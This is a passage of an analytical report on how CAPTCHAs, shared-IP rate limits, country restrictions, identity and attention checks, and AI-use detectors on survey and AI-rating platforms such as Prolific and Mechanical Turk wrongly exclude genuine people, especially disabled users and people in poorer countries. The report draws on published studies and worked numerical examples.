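| Math | 89.2% | 90% |
| Categories | 70.3% | 96% |

Pauses greatly helped Bao and colleagues' participants, although probably few of them used a screen reader. The extra time must therefore do more than keep a screen reader's voice from overlapping with the recording. It also lets people type each character before they hear the next one, so they have less to remember. Differences between the two columns are harder to interpret because the recordings, the amount of practice and the participants' command of English all varied.

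### Whether invisible scoring removes the barrier

Invisible scoring, as in Google's reCAPTCHA v3, removes the puzzle. W3C welcomes this approach because a blind or deaf person whom the system rates as very likely human meets no obstacle. For that person, it is better than any of the designs above.

Scores of this kind depend partly on behaviour, which can create difficulty for people the system does not recognise. According to W3C, the previous version of reCAPTCHA, which used an "I'm not a robot" checkbox, recorded mouse movements, keyboard navigation and clicks, along with browser plugins and Google cookies. A screen reader user may never touch the mouse, a switch user may move through a page at regular intervals, and dictated text can arrive in a single burst. Each of these patterns could resemble a program's behaviour, and a scoring system trained mainly on people using a mouse and keyboard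 may treat them as suspicious.

There is some indirect evidence that checkbox CAPTCHAs give extra puzzles to people who use assistive technology. W3C reports widespread complaints that people who navigated by keyboard, as many of these users do, could no longer pass with the checkbox alone and had to solve a traditional puzzle. But W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page were mostly successful. It also found that private browsing and blocked cookies could trigger the puzzle, so keyboard use may not have been the only cause.

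A direct test would compare the scores of people known to use assistive technology with those of other people on the same pages. None of the studies described here did so. The low reCAPTCHA scores that Rilla and colleagues found do not answer the question either, because any of them could have come from a bot, a careless respondent or a person using a switch.

The consequences of a low score depend on the site. Google suggests a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, or a review by a moderator. But a deaf person can't use a code given in a voice call, and someone without an accessible phone can't use one sent by text message. The site may also bring back the old picture puzzle. A survey company can discard the answers of anyone with a low score without that person ever learning that there was a test, whereas people who fail a visible CAPTCHA at least know that they have failed.

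Sometimes the audio alternative is also unavailable. W3C describes users who asked reCAPTCHA for the audio version and received a message that began, "Your computer or network may be sending automated queries." A blind person who is given a picture puzzle and then gets this message has no way to continue. The message mentions the network, so other people's traffic may have triggered it.

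## Shared internet addresses, slow connections and country lists

Filters can also reject people because of how or where they connect. A website receives each visitor's internet protocol (IP) address, the number it sends pages to. Many filters treat each address as if it belonged to one person and limit or block it if it sends too much traffic or has a bad history, but some people share an address with hundreds of strangers.

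### How strangers come to share an address

The older and still common addressing system, IPv4, has room for only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries that hand them out had used up their free stock by the early 2010s. Its successor, IPv6, has far more, but the switch has been slow. Internet providers have therefore stretched their existing addresses with carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which works as follows:

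1. A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home.
2. The provider gives the router a private address too, instead of a public one of its own.
3. When data leaves the provider's network, the provider's equipment replaces the private address with a public one that it uses for many customers at once.
4. The website sees only the public address. When it replies, the equipment looks up which customer opened the connection and passes the reply on.

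Giotsas and Fayed, two researchers at Cloudflare, report in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or even thousands of users can share one address. A virtual private network (VPN) also hides many users behind one address, but customers behind CGNAT, unlike VPN users, did not choose to share one and usually do not know that they do.

Address sharing is most common where the internet grew late. Registries gave out the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, mainly to organisations in North America and Europe. Mobile networks, which many people in poorer countries depend on, also tend to use CGNAT. Giotsas and Fayed found that shared addresses make up an especially large proportion of all addresses in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African addresses also had the largest number of distinct browsers behind them, so blocking one probably affects more people than blocking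 an address elsewhere. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of slides from July 2025 by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues on the same research, lists Brazil, India and the United States as having the largest numbers of shared addresses.

### A daily cap shared by 500 people

Voting sites such as Arena limit votes per address to stop one person from voting many times. Suppose a site counts at most 20 votes per address per day, and 25 people who share an address cast four votes each in one day. The site counts the first 20 of these 100 votes and discards the other 80. Someone who casts four votes from an address of their own loses none.

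The false positive rate is therefore 80% for people at the shared address and zero for everyone else, although they all behaved the same way. If votes from addresses like this one made up 10% of all genuine votes, their share after filtering would be about 2%. The filter also keeps only the earliest votes from the address, so one person who casts 20 votes in the morning leaves no allowance for the other 499 people.

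The loss depends on how many of the people who share the address visit the site. If only five of the 500 had visited, their 20 votes would have fitted under the cap. Raising the cap to 100 would keep every vote in the example, but it would let one dishonest person at that address vote 100 times.

A block does more damage than a cap, because all 500 people then lose access over one person's misuse. Ofcom, the UK's telecommunications regulator, warned in 2015 that blocking a CGNAT address could affect a provider's "entire subscriber base".

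### What Cloudflare measured

Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and sells them bot-blocking tools, so it can see how sites treat shared addresses. But a web request doesn't show whether it came through CGNAT. For their October 2025 study, Giotsas and Fayed first had to collect addresses they could classify by other means.

The researchers used two sources to identify CGNAT addresses. The first was traceroute, a tool that lists the machines data passes through on its way to a destination. They ran it from over 9,000 measurement devices around the world. If an address from the range reserved for CGNAT appeared between the home router and the public address, the connection was almost certainly shared. The second was public records, in which some providers label addresses with terms such as "cgnat". These records can be out of date, so the researchers also used customer and market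 reports to check that the provider used CGNAT. To identify VPN and proxy addresses, they consulted public directories and subscribed to several VPN services to see which addresses they were given.

This produced 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 that were not shared on a large scale. The researchers used a 1% sample of Cloudflare's request logs to train a classifier to distinguish the three types, based on the variety of browsers and sites visited, the timing of connections and the number of requests. Variety mattered more than the number of requests, because a program on a rented server may send many requests that look alike, while thousands of households use many different browsers and visit unrelated sites.

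The classifier also used data from the 256 neighbouring addresses in the same block, which helped separate CGNAT from VPNs because providers usually assign whole blocks to CGNAT, while VPN addresses are more scattered. On blocks it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 98% of the time. Always answering "not shared" would have been right about 69% of the time if the test data had the same mix of types. Giotsas and colleagues also report 96% accuracy on separate data from a list of proxies and a mobile broadband provider. Accuracy could be lower for providers that leave no trace in public records, since few of them would be in the training data.

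Giotsas and Fayed ran the classifier on live traffic and compared how Cloudflare and its customers treated the different addresses. Cloudflare's bot detector, which scores each request, labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from CGNAT addresses as automated, against 4.7% for other addresses. The means differed more, at 7% for CGNAT addresses and 13.1% for the others, because some unshared addresses sent only bot traffic. Most CGNAT addresses stayed below 15%, as expected when many ordinary people share an address with a few bots.

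Yet CGNAT addresses ran into rate limits three times as often as other addresses. Website owners set these limits, which restrict how many requests an address may send in a given time. According to the slides, shared addresses sent proportionally 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, so a crowd of ordinary visitors could easily exceed a limit meant for one person. The error therefore lay mainly in how site owners applied their rules. A more accurate bot detector would not have corrected it, because a site that counts requests per address will limit a busy address even if every request looks human.

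The evidence on the detector is weaker than the evidence on the limits. Similar flag rates do not prove similar false positive rates, because the researchers did not know which requests came from people. If shared addresses carry fewer bots, a detector that flags shared and unshared addresses equally often may make more mistakes on the shared ones. The threefold difference also covers websites of every kind, and some of the traffic that the limits stopped was probably abusive. No one yet knows how often rating platforms lose genuine contributions this way.

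Cloudflare had tried to address the problem in 2021, when it announced in *Multi-User IP Address Detection* that it would raise rate limits for shared addresses by a conservative factor, to keep the limits useful. The later study suggests that this did not close the gap.

### When a platform distrusts the connection

Prolific, which recruits people for surveys and AI evaluation, describes similar problems in its help pages. A participant may get an error when starting a study because an outside service has flagged their internet address. The help page *PEC-SUB-0002 error* says the cause may be "previous misuse by others in your network" or by someone who had the address before. Prolific cannot lift the flag, though some flags expire after a week or two. The participant keeps their account and can work from another address.

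Prolific suggests restarting the router, using a phone as a hotspot, or going to a friend's home. This advice is reasonable for people with several connections, but not for those whose only connection is a phone. A new address from the same mobile provider may also be shared and have a bad history.

False VPN detection has harsher consequences. According to Prolific's *VPN guidance*, the company bans VPNs because they can hide where a participant lives. Prolific's *PEC-AB-0003 error* says that an account is automatically put on hold when a VPN is detected, and that a second detection can make the hold permanent. Participants must contact Prolific and confirm that they understand the ban to have the first hold lifted. But workplace, university and public Wi-Fi can trigger the detector, and Prolific acknowledges that some mobile and home internet providers route traffic in a similar way. It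 recommends a personal home network, which people who rely on a library or workplace for internet access may not have.

Location checks can also affect travellers. Prolific's *PEC-AB-0002 error* appears when someone connects from a country other than the one on their account. They may be unable to take studies on that connection, and they cannot withdraw their earnings until they return. The system may identify the location correctly and still block an honest participant who is on holiday.

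These pages show that Prolific's checks flag genuine people, but they give no error rates, so the address checks may catch many more impostors than honest participants, or far fewer.

### Slow connections and old devices

Slow or unstable connections could plausibly lead to wrongful removal, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for shared addresses. The effect is inferred from how websites measure time and keep track of visitors rather than from measured rates of wrongful removal.

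Suppose a page takes 20 seconds to load and a person then answers in 15 seconds. If the site starts its clock when it sends the page, it records 35 seconds. A filter that treats long delays as a sign of inattention could flag this person, while someone who took just as long to answer on a fast connection would pass. The delay can also hide carelessness, because a person who clicks after three seconds is recorded as taking 23. Prolific lets researchers automatically reject exceptionally fast submissions, and a slow connection makes a person less likely to be rejected this way.

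Fixed time limits are a more obvious risk. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a now-closed marketplace for small paid tasks, set a time limit for each task and offered the task to someone else when time ran out, according to its *FAQs*. A worker whose connection failed near the end could lose the task, as could a disabled worker who needed longer.

A phone that reconnects after a dropped connection may also receive a new internet address. A site set up for one address per session could then treat the returning visitor as a second person, or as someone who has passed the task to a friend. Many sites instead recognise visitors by a login or cookie.

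Old devices may not be able to run a check. Prolific asks participants to use the latest version of one of five browsers, and some older phones cannot install it. Their owners may see only a blank page or an endless loading symbol.

### Which countries platforms accept

Country lists exclude people on purpose, so the people they turn away are not false positives. In early 2026, Prolific accepted participants from 36 countries. These included Brazil, Croatia and all members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, except Turkey, Lithuania, Colombia and Costa Rica. The list did not include India or any African country. In April, *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026) announced five additions, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Prolific then had more than 245,000 active participants, over 13,000 of whom had passed an assessment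 for evaluating AI.

People who live elsewhere can join a waitlist, but Prolific doesn't promise them a place (*What is the sign-up waitlist?*). The restriction is based on residence, not nationality, so a Nigerian living in Germany may apply. Prolific's *Participant FAQs* says the company leaves out some countries because restrictions and regulations prevent it from confidently verifying identity documents there. This is a real difficulty for a company that promises its customers verified people. It also means that a person's chance of being heard depends partly on whether their government's documents are easy to check from abroad.

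Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The closure also removed its workers from two other Amazon services, which companies used to label data and to have people review AI outputs.

While it operated, Mechanical Turk accepted workers from more countries than Prolific, but on unequal terms. Many workers outside the United States could receive their earnings only as Amazon gift cards. The blog Behind the Enemy Lines (2017) explained that an applicant's chance of approval depended on how well Amazon could verify identities in their country under US financial rules. Its author assumed that Amazon had set up these procedures first in countries with many potential customers, which were not always those with many potential workers.

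The companies and researchers who posted tasks added their own restrictions. *What I Have Learned From International Turkers* (Kauffman, 2021) describes how some of them admitted only US workers when they wanted English speakers, either because the platform's more precise settings cost extra or because they did not understand those settings. Kauffman, a US worker and organiser, points out that not everyone in the United States speaks English and that many people elsewhere do. A country rule used this way produces something like false positives, because it rejects people who have the quality the customer wanted. One worker abroad told Kauffman's group that a single customer supplied 70% of their work.

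Some platforms also turn people away because they have no way to pay them. Clickworker, a German platform for small online tasks, tells people not to register if none of its payment methods works in their country.

People in poorer countries still do AI work despite these lists. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, a report for the news agency AFP, Rojas writes that the sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed workers from 30 countries and found that most data labellers live in low-wage countries. But labelling tasks such as outlining objects in photographs give workers little say over how a chatbot should behave. If a developer buys its preference data from a platform that excludes a country, the data contains no responses from that country's residents, and reweighting cannot add them.

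### Identity checks

People in accepted countries still have to prove who they are. Sinha (2025) reports in *Prolific in 2025* that applicants go through more than 50 identity and behaviour checks and that 55% pass. Prolific also occasionally asks participants for a video selfie to confirm that the same person is still using the account.

Given the pass rate, some genuine people must fail if fewer than 45% of applicants are fake. For example, if 20% were fake and the checks caught them all, 25 of every 80 genuine applicants (31%) would have failed. Some of them might have deserved to fail, since the checks also cover attention and comprehension. Sinha does not break the rate down by country, disability, skin colour or type of device, so it cannot show whether genuine people in some groups fail more often than others.

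The identity check may fail some genuine participants. A blind person may have trouble centring their face in the picture, and a video upload can fail on a weak connection. A person whose appearance has changed since their identity photograph was taken may not match it. These are only possible causes of failure, and Prolific's figures can't be used to estimate how common they are.

On Mechanical Turk, a worker who failed the automatic identity check could upload a government document for staff to review. If that failed too, Amazon suspended the account. This kind of appeal helps people the software misjudged, but not those who lack a document the reviewers accept.

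### The Remotasks withdrawals

A platform can also withdraw from a country after using workers there for years. Remotasks belongs to Scale AI, a US company that supplies training data to AI developers. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) describes it as supporting the company's data annotation business. In March 2024, Remotasks cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, according to Gold, a journalist summarising an investigation by the news site Rest of World. It had also stopped accepting new workers in several other countries, including India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland.

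Many workers found out only when they tried to log in and read that Remotasks was "unable to provide service in your location". A company spokesperson attributed the withdrawals to "enhanced security protocols" and the lack of warning to an administrative error. Scale later gave AFP a different explanation for Kenya, saying it had reduced its presence there but had closed workers' accounts for breaking its rules.

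The two explanations could both be true if the company found widespread rule-breaking and decided to leave. But the company also shut out workers who had broken no rules, and it excluded them because of their country, whatever prompted the closure.

The workers and the company also disagree about whether Remotasks paid them. Okinyi (2024) collected testimony from fellow former workers in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*. Their problems began in December 2023, when the payment service AirTM said it was investigating money earned through Remotasks. AirTM later froze accounts, saying that people had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. Scale told AFP that it had paid for all completed tasks. It told CBS News, more narrowly, that it had paid for work "in line with our community guidelines", which could exclude work that the company considered a violation.

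Scale did have a serious quality problem. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that contractors flooded a programme for training Google's AI systems with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish and GPT-generated text, and many of the contractors still got paid. This gives some support to the claims about security, but it does not show that workers in Kenya, Nigeria or Pakistan sent more spam than workers in countries that kept access.

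People also trade in accounts to get round country rules. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a messaging group whose organiser, using a Kenyan phone number, offered verified accounts for Outlier, another Scale platform. The accounts were registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Such sales make it harder for a company to know who is doing its work, which is a good reason to check identities. They also weaken the case for excluding whole countries, because exclusion keeps out honest applicants but not people willing to buy an account, whose answers then enter the data under the wrong nationality.

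The exclusions continued after the events of 2024. In May 2026, Okeke reported in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that the most valuable AI training platforms were still shutting Nigerians out.

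## Attention checks, time limits and rejected work

People who pass the checks on their device, address and identity can start the task. The operator then looks for careless answering, using attention checks, time limits and rules against repetitive answers. These checks find careless people. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, 2021) found that people who failed such a check were also more likely to rush, skip questions and contradict themselves. But with all of these checks, the operator infers carelessness from behaviour that can have other causes.

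### How each check works and goes wrong

An instructed-answer question tells people which option to choose. *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures* (Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that explains it is checking that an attentive person, not a program, is answering, then tells people to answer "Strongly disagree" to the next statement. Someone who skips the instruction will probably fail, but so may someone who misreads it or clicks the wrong button.

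Others understand the instruction but refuse to follow it. In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, Silber found that 61% of people who failed an attention check seemed to have done so deliberately. More people passed when the question gave an understandable reason for the instruction. People who refuse have read the question, so their failure does not show inattention, though they may also be uncooperative in the rest of the survey.

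A trap question asks about something that is impossible or very rare. In an experiment on five survey panels, *Are You For Real* (Geisen, 2023) treated it as a sign of poor quality if people claimed to be familiar with a vaccine maker that does not exist, or reported a diagnosis that fewer than 0.5% of people have. An honest person might confuse the invented company with a real one, but the disease question flags everyone who has the disease and answers truthfully, which could be up to 50 people in a sample of 10,000.

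Minimum times flag people who finish too quickly. According to Rettig and Blom (2024), very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but researchers have struggled to find a cut-off that separates attentive people from inattentive ones. A practised rater who already knows the instructions can be fast and careful. Such limits are also easy to get round. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that workers said they often do something else until the minimum time has passed.

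Maximum time limits remove people who take too long, on the assumption that they have stopped paying attention. They can also remove people who use a screen reader or need a break. In a survey of disabled workers (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022, *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*), the slowest respondents spent close to an hour on a questionnaire that the researchers had expected to take 20 minutes, and explained that they had stopped to rest or stretch.

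Straight-lining rules flag people who give the same answer to a series of questions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people classified 20 texts, and the researchers looked for anyone who had answered all "Yes" or all "No". Honest raters can also do this. If a careful rater has a 90% chance of answering "No" to each text, independently of the others, about one in eight such raters will answer "No" to all 20. The researchers kept the flagged respondents in their main analysis, and removing them hardly changed the measured effect of giving raters better instructions.

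### Who fails

The polling company Gallup tested how much the strictness of the rules matters. In 2023 it surveyed 6,178 people from six opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for a reward. Raynes and Marlar's *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels* describes 20 possible signs of careless answering and four rules for removing people based on them.

| Rule | Who is removed | Share of the sample |
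|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Anyone with 10 or more flags | 1.0% |
| Moderate | Anyone with 6 or more flags | 9.8% |
| Strict | Anyone with 2 or more flags | 43.6% |
| Custom | Anyone with at least one of seven selected flags | 45.9% |

The two strictest rules brought the results slightly closer to 24 benchmark figures but removed almost half the sample. Under all four rules, the people removed were somewhat more likely to describe themselves as younger, less educated, Hispanic or from the South. Once Raynes and Marlar accounted for age, however, Hispanic respondents had more flags than others only among the middle-aged. Some of the differences may also come from impostors, as in the Pew study by Mercer.

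A strict rule that removes people after two flags can greatly magnify a difference in error rates. Suppose each of the 20 tests wrongly flags 15% of genuine people in one group and 3% of other genuine people, and the errors are independent. The strict rule would then remove 82% of the group and 12% of the others. The moderate rule would remove 7% of the group and almost none of the others. Real flags overlap, so the actual figures would differ, but a low limit on flags is risky for anyone who sets off several tests.

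Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers*, found that attention checks reduced noise, but that using only one was not the best way to improve data quality. Passing was also related to politically relevant characteristics, so excluding people who failed made the results less applicable to the public. Researchers have continued to use single checks. In a 2019 survey for *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion*, one early question removed 1,649 of the 3,465 people who started.

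Failure rates also differ between countries. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* describes a survey with two attention checks. Of the people who reached each check, 4% failed the first and 24% failed the second. Respondents from Brazil, India and Türkiye failed much more often than those from Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom.

The researchers tested the checks by confirming that the people removed were the kinds who typically fail: younger, male and less educated respondents. This is weak evidence that the checks worked. A check that wrongly removed attentive people with little schooling, perhaps because its wording was difficult, would produce the same pattern.

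In a smaller study, *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, 55 of 407 US students failed at least one check. Students who identified as Black or African American failed more often, while gender, age, year in school and employment made no significant difference. Removing those who failed barely changed how consistently students answered related questions about worry, stress, anxiety and depression.

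There is little evidence on disability. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 919 people who met all the inclusion criteria with 33 who failed attention checks. The checks were lenient. People learned when they had answered wrongly and could try again, and they failed only if they needed four attempts at one check or seven in total. The two groups differed significantly on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on ADHD, autism, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

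People with these traits may be more likely to fail, but careless answers could also produce this result. The questionnaires recorded self-reported traits, not diagnoses, and someone who clicks at random through a list of symptoms that most people lack will appear to have many of them. The excluded group had only 33 people, too few for the study to separate the two explanations.

*ADHD Characteristics Are Linked to Divergent Risk-Taking Behaviors* surveyed 888 Dutch adults in 2025 and removed 277 of them (31%) as probably careless. If ADHD makes people more likely to fail checks for carelessness, studies of ADHD that use them lose some of the participants they most need.

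None of the studies described here reports how often people with dyslexia fail attention checks, or compares people answering in their first language with people answering in a second. Dyslexia could make failure more likely, because many checks depend on noticing one instruction in a block of text.

Some AI researchers have avoided the problem by leaving out attention checks. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) compared how well language models and people work out what characters in a story think about each other's thoughts. The study used no attention checks, partly because earlier work had linked them to the under-representation of young and less educated people. Instead, the researchers relied on the survey company Qualtrics to remove gibberish, machine-generated text and nonsensical answers.

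### How one rejection leads to others

On platforms for paid tasks, people who fail a check can lose pay and future work. Rejecting work means refusing to pay for it, which is different from excluding it from the data. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues explain in *Taking a HIT* that Mechanical Turk's rules allowed requesters, the companies and researchers who posted tasks, to refuse payment and still keep the work.

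People can also be paid for answers that researchers discard. In a Prolific study for *Hey, guess what* (2026), nine people failed the attention checks. Prolific's system flagged only one of them as too fast, and the researchers could reject only that person's work. They had turned on automatic approval, so the other eight were paid, but their answers did not count as usable. This is kinder than a rejection, but people who are paid have little reason to suspect that their answers were discarded.

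A rejection can limit a worker's access to later tasks because platforms record each worker's approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that requesters have approved. Many requesters admit only workers with a high rate. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), for example, required a rate above 97% and more than 5,000 approved tasks.

If a worker has 500 approved tasks and no rejections, and one requester rejects 20 more tasks in a batch, perhaps because of a faulty check, the worker's approval rate falls to 96.2%. The worker then loses access to every task that requires a rate above 97%. To get back above 97%, the worker needs 147 approvals without another rejection, all from tasks with a lower requirement.

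A threshold can also turn a small difference in rejections into complete exclusion. If requesters reject 2% of most people's work but 4% of a disabled worker's, their approval rates will eventually settle near 98% and 96%. A 97% requirement would then exclude only the disabled worker, even though requesters approve nearly everything either submits. Someone who works half as fast also needs twice as many hours to reach the 5,000-task minimum.

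Workers with high approval rates can still fail a requester's checks. In the study that required an approval rate above 97%, the researchers discarded 113 of 273 submissions because the workers had failed at least four of ten attention checks. Earlier requesters may have approved careless work, or these checks may have been too hard for some attentive people.

Workers describe many rejections that had nothing to do with carelessness. McInnis and colleagues analysed 1,092 comments by 391 US workers about Mechanical Turk's rules, 437 of which concerned rejection. One worker entered the code shown at the end of a survey and then learned that it was an "old code". Another lost payment for failing to follow a translation section that the survey did not contain. A third had two tasks rejected because pressing Enter had submitted them too early. These accounts do not include the requesters' replies,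 but the workers also accepted that careless or dishonest work deserved rejection.

Turkopticon, a site where workers rate requesters, later hosted a petition called *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*. It asked Mechanical Turk to cap the number of rejections that could affect a worker's approval rate when a requester rejected everything, and gave ten a day as an example. With that cap, the worker's approval rate in the case above would have fallen only to 98%, but requesters could still have refused payment for all 20 tasks.

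### What disabled workers reported

The research on disabled workers comes mainly from Mechanical Turk between 2015 and 2022. That platform has since closed, but some of the problems come from web forms and time limits that are not specific to it.

Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, ran an automated accessibility checker on 100 survey tasks. Only two met the most basic level of W3C's accessibility guidelines. In 95 surveys, the code did not properly identify parts of the form, such as menus, to a screen reader. In 56, a form had no submit button, which can prevent people who rely on a keyboard from sending their answers. The researchers checked only the first page of each survey, and an automated checker cannot show whether a particular person could have finished.

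Faults like these could make people fail an attention check even though they are paying attention. If the code does not connect the words "strongly agree" to a button, a screen reader may announce only that there is a button. A blind person who understands the instruction would then have to guess which option to select.

Several studies found that time limits caused difficulty for disabled workers. Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Accessible Crowdwork*, interviewed 17 disabled workers and job coaches and surveyed 631 disabled adults, about 12% of whom had done crowdwork. Among those workers, 28% had struggled to complete tasks in the previous three months. The researchers warned that requesters' task designs could damage disabled workers' reputations, and recommended flexible time limits. Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks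 on Mechanical Turk*, surveyed 1,000 workers, then ran a second survey and interviews. They found that completion times often did not allow for disabled workers' needs, which sometimes led to anxiety.

Rechkemmer and Yin compared 181 disabled workers with 916 others in October 2020. Of the disabled workers, 40% said they had difficulty finishing tasks on time more often than "sometimes". Their average answer on a five-point scale was about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the other workers'. Yet for tasks they finished on time, the two groups reported using a similar share of the time allowed. A requester who looked only at completed work might therefore see no sign that the limit was too short for some people.

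In a follow-up survey of 31 disabled workers, nine said they had lost tasks or pay because a task was incompatible with their condition. One man with a neuromuscular disease said he was usually "twice as slow" as others because he could not click quickly enough. A woman with depression made mistakes during a bad period, had work rejected and stopped working on the platform for a while. Others blamed rejections on thinking differently from most people, a problem that also arises when platforms remove raters for disagreeing with the majority.

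Newer AI projects use similar checks. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a project that collected preference data in several countries, researchers and a vendor removed more than 350 raters who had failed multiple quality or performance checks. Raters had to pass attention tests and explain some of their choices in writing. The project mainly gave raters extra guidance before removing them, which probably kept some genuine people from being removed. But written explanations also test writing skill, so a rater with dyslexia could judge the answers well and still explain the choice poorly.

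### Why false answers matter most in small groups

Rechkemmer and Yin's survey relied on workers to say whether they were disabled. The researchers removed unreliable responses, such as repeat entries and surveys completed in under a minute, but someone who carelessly agreed with everything and took longer than a minute could still have counted as a disabled worker with frequent difficulties. This is a weakness of the survey and also a reason for stricter checks. In the follow-up, the researchers judged three of the 34 responses to be spam.

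False answers distort results most for small groups, because even a few impostors can outnumber the real members. Suppose 10,000 people take a survey, including 50 who are blind and 200 who are joking. If half of the jokers claim to be blind, they make up two-thirds of the 150 apparently blind respondents, although jokers are only 2% of the sample. If 10% of the blind people and 80% of the jokers choose a certain answer, the survey result for blind people will be 57%.

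A check that removed 80% of the jokers and 15% of the blind people would lower this estimate to 32%. It would wrongly remove seven or eight blind people, but the survey would represent blind people's views better.

Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reports that some teenagers have falsely claimed in national health surveys to be blind. In one opt-in poll, 12% of US adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew found that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls were bogus, compared with 1% in surveys that recruited people at random. The bogus respondents often claimed to be young or Hispanic, as in Mercer's study.

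Relaxing the checks for a group can therefore misrepresent that group. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and the pollster YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked the same question in a more rigorous survey and found that 3% did. According to Undark, YouGov then discovered that its staff had relaxed their standards for people under 30 to get a large enough sample. YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, said they should have excluded about half of those respondents.

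However, a strict check helps only if it catches people who give false answers. Another Pew study, *Strategies for Detecting Insincere Respondents in Online Polling* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2021), examined 375,834 written answers from six online sources. These helped identify insincere respondents without relying on multiple-choice questions, which are easier to fake. Two common checks, one for attention and one for speed, missed most of them. Someone who wants the reward can read an instruction, select the required option and then make up the other answers.

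The case for strict checks is much weaker when a check catches few jokers. If the check in the example caught only 30% of them, it would still remove seven or eight blind people, but the estimate would fall only from 57% to 54%, and jokers would still make up 62% of the apparently blind respondents.

A trap question about an impossible or very unlikely experience catches people who say "yes" to everything, even if they have read the question. Kennedy and colleagues found that insincere respondents tended to choose positive answers instead of answering at random. This may explain why trap questions worked well in Mercer's later study, while the older attention and speed checks missed so many people. A question about an invented company can detect the same habit as one about a rare disease, without flagging people who have the disease.

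## Checks for bots and AI-written answers

Capable AI systems now pass most attention checks, so platforms have begun to look for AI more directly. Some checks record how a person works on the page, and others analyse the text they write.

Prolific has published more about its checks than most platforms. Its help page for researchers, *What are authenticity checks?*, describes two. The LLM check looks for signs, such as pasting text or switching tabs, that a participant used a chatbot to answer free-text questions. The bot check looks for signs that an AI agent or script completed the study, and it covers every type of question. Both analyse participants' behaviour rather than the wording of their answers. Researchers normally choose whether to use them, but both are on by default in AI Task Builder, Prolific's tool for creating AI annotation and evaluation tasks.

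### What the checks could mistake for AI

The help page tells researchers not to use the bot check in studies that require accessibility tools, a virtual machine, or a specific device, such as a tablet. This advice covers few of the people who might need it, because a blind participant needs a screen reader in every study and hardly any study requires one. A researcher with an ordinary rating task would see no reason to turn the check off.

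Prolific does not say that either check flags people who use assistive technology. The risks below are inferred from how these tools work and from the behaviour such checks commonly record.

| Way of working | What a website may record | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation | A long answer with few or no keystrokes, or text pasted from another program | Pasting from a chatbot |
| Text expansion, which turns a short code into a full phrase | Far fewer keystrokes than characters | Pasting, or a script filling in the box |
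| Screen reader | Clicks without any mouse movement before them | An automated browser |
| Keyboard only | No mouse movement, and regular steps from one element to the next | A script moving through the form |

Prolific may already allow for some of this. Its LLM check combines more than 15 kinds of behaviour, and the company keeps some of its signals secret so that cheats cannot avoid them. *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection* (Banks, 2025) acknowledges that legitimate participants sometimes trigger the company's systems, but does not say who they are.

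Keystroke logging is a simpler check, but it could wrongly flag people who dictate their answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) recorded keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer. Researchers then checked by hand whether the recorded keystrokes could have produced the answer. About 9% of participants had submitted answers consistent with AI assistance or some other outside help. A dictated answer would fail the same check because the participant didn't type it.

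Most of the people they flagged were probably not dictating. On average, the flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with someone else in the study. But a few honest people among the 80 or so flagged would hardly change these averages.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used narrower rules because 30.7% of the responses they analysed involved some copying or pasting. They flagged people who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. This rule doesn't flag someone who only runs their own answer through a grammar checker. They also flagged anyone who pasted text into every open question, which would include a person who dictates each answer in another program. Xu and Malkin thought few people would write their answers elsewhere,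 since browsers have built-in spell checkers, but this assumption is weaker for disabled people. Tab switching alone produced many false positives and misses when compared with their other signs of AI use.

### Prolific's test of 125 people

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes Prolific's own test of the bot check. The company recruited 125 people to take a survey containing seven detection methods, and had five AI agents take the same survey 25 times each.

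| Method | Agents caught (sensitivity) | People passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
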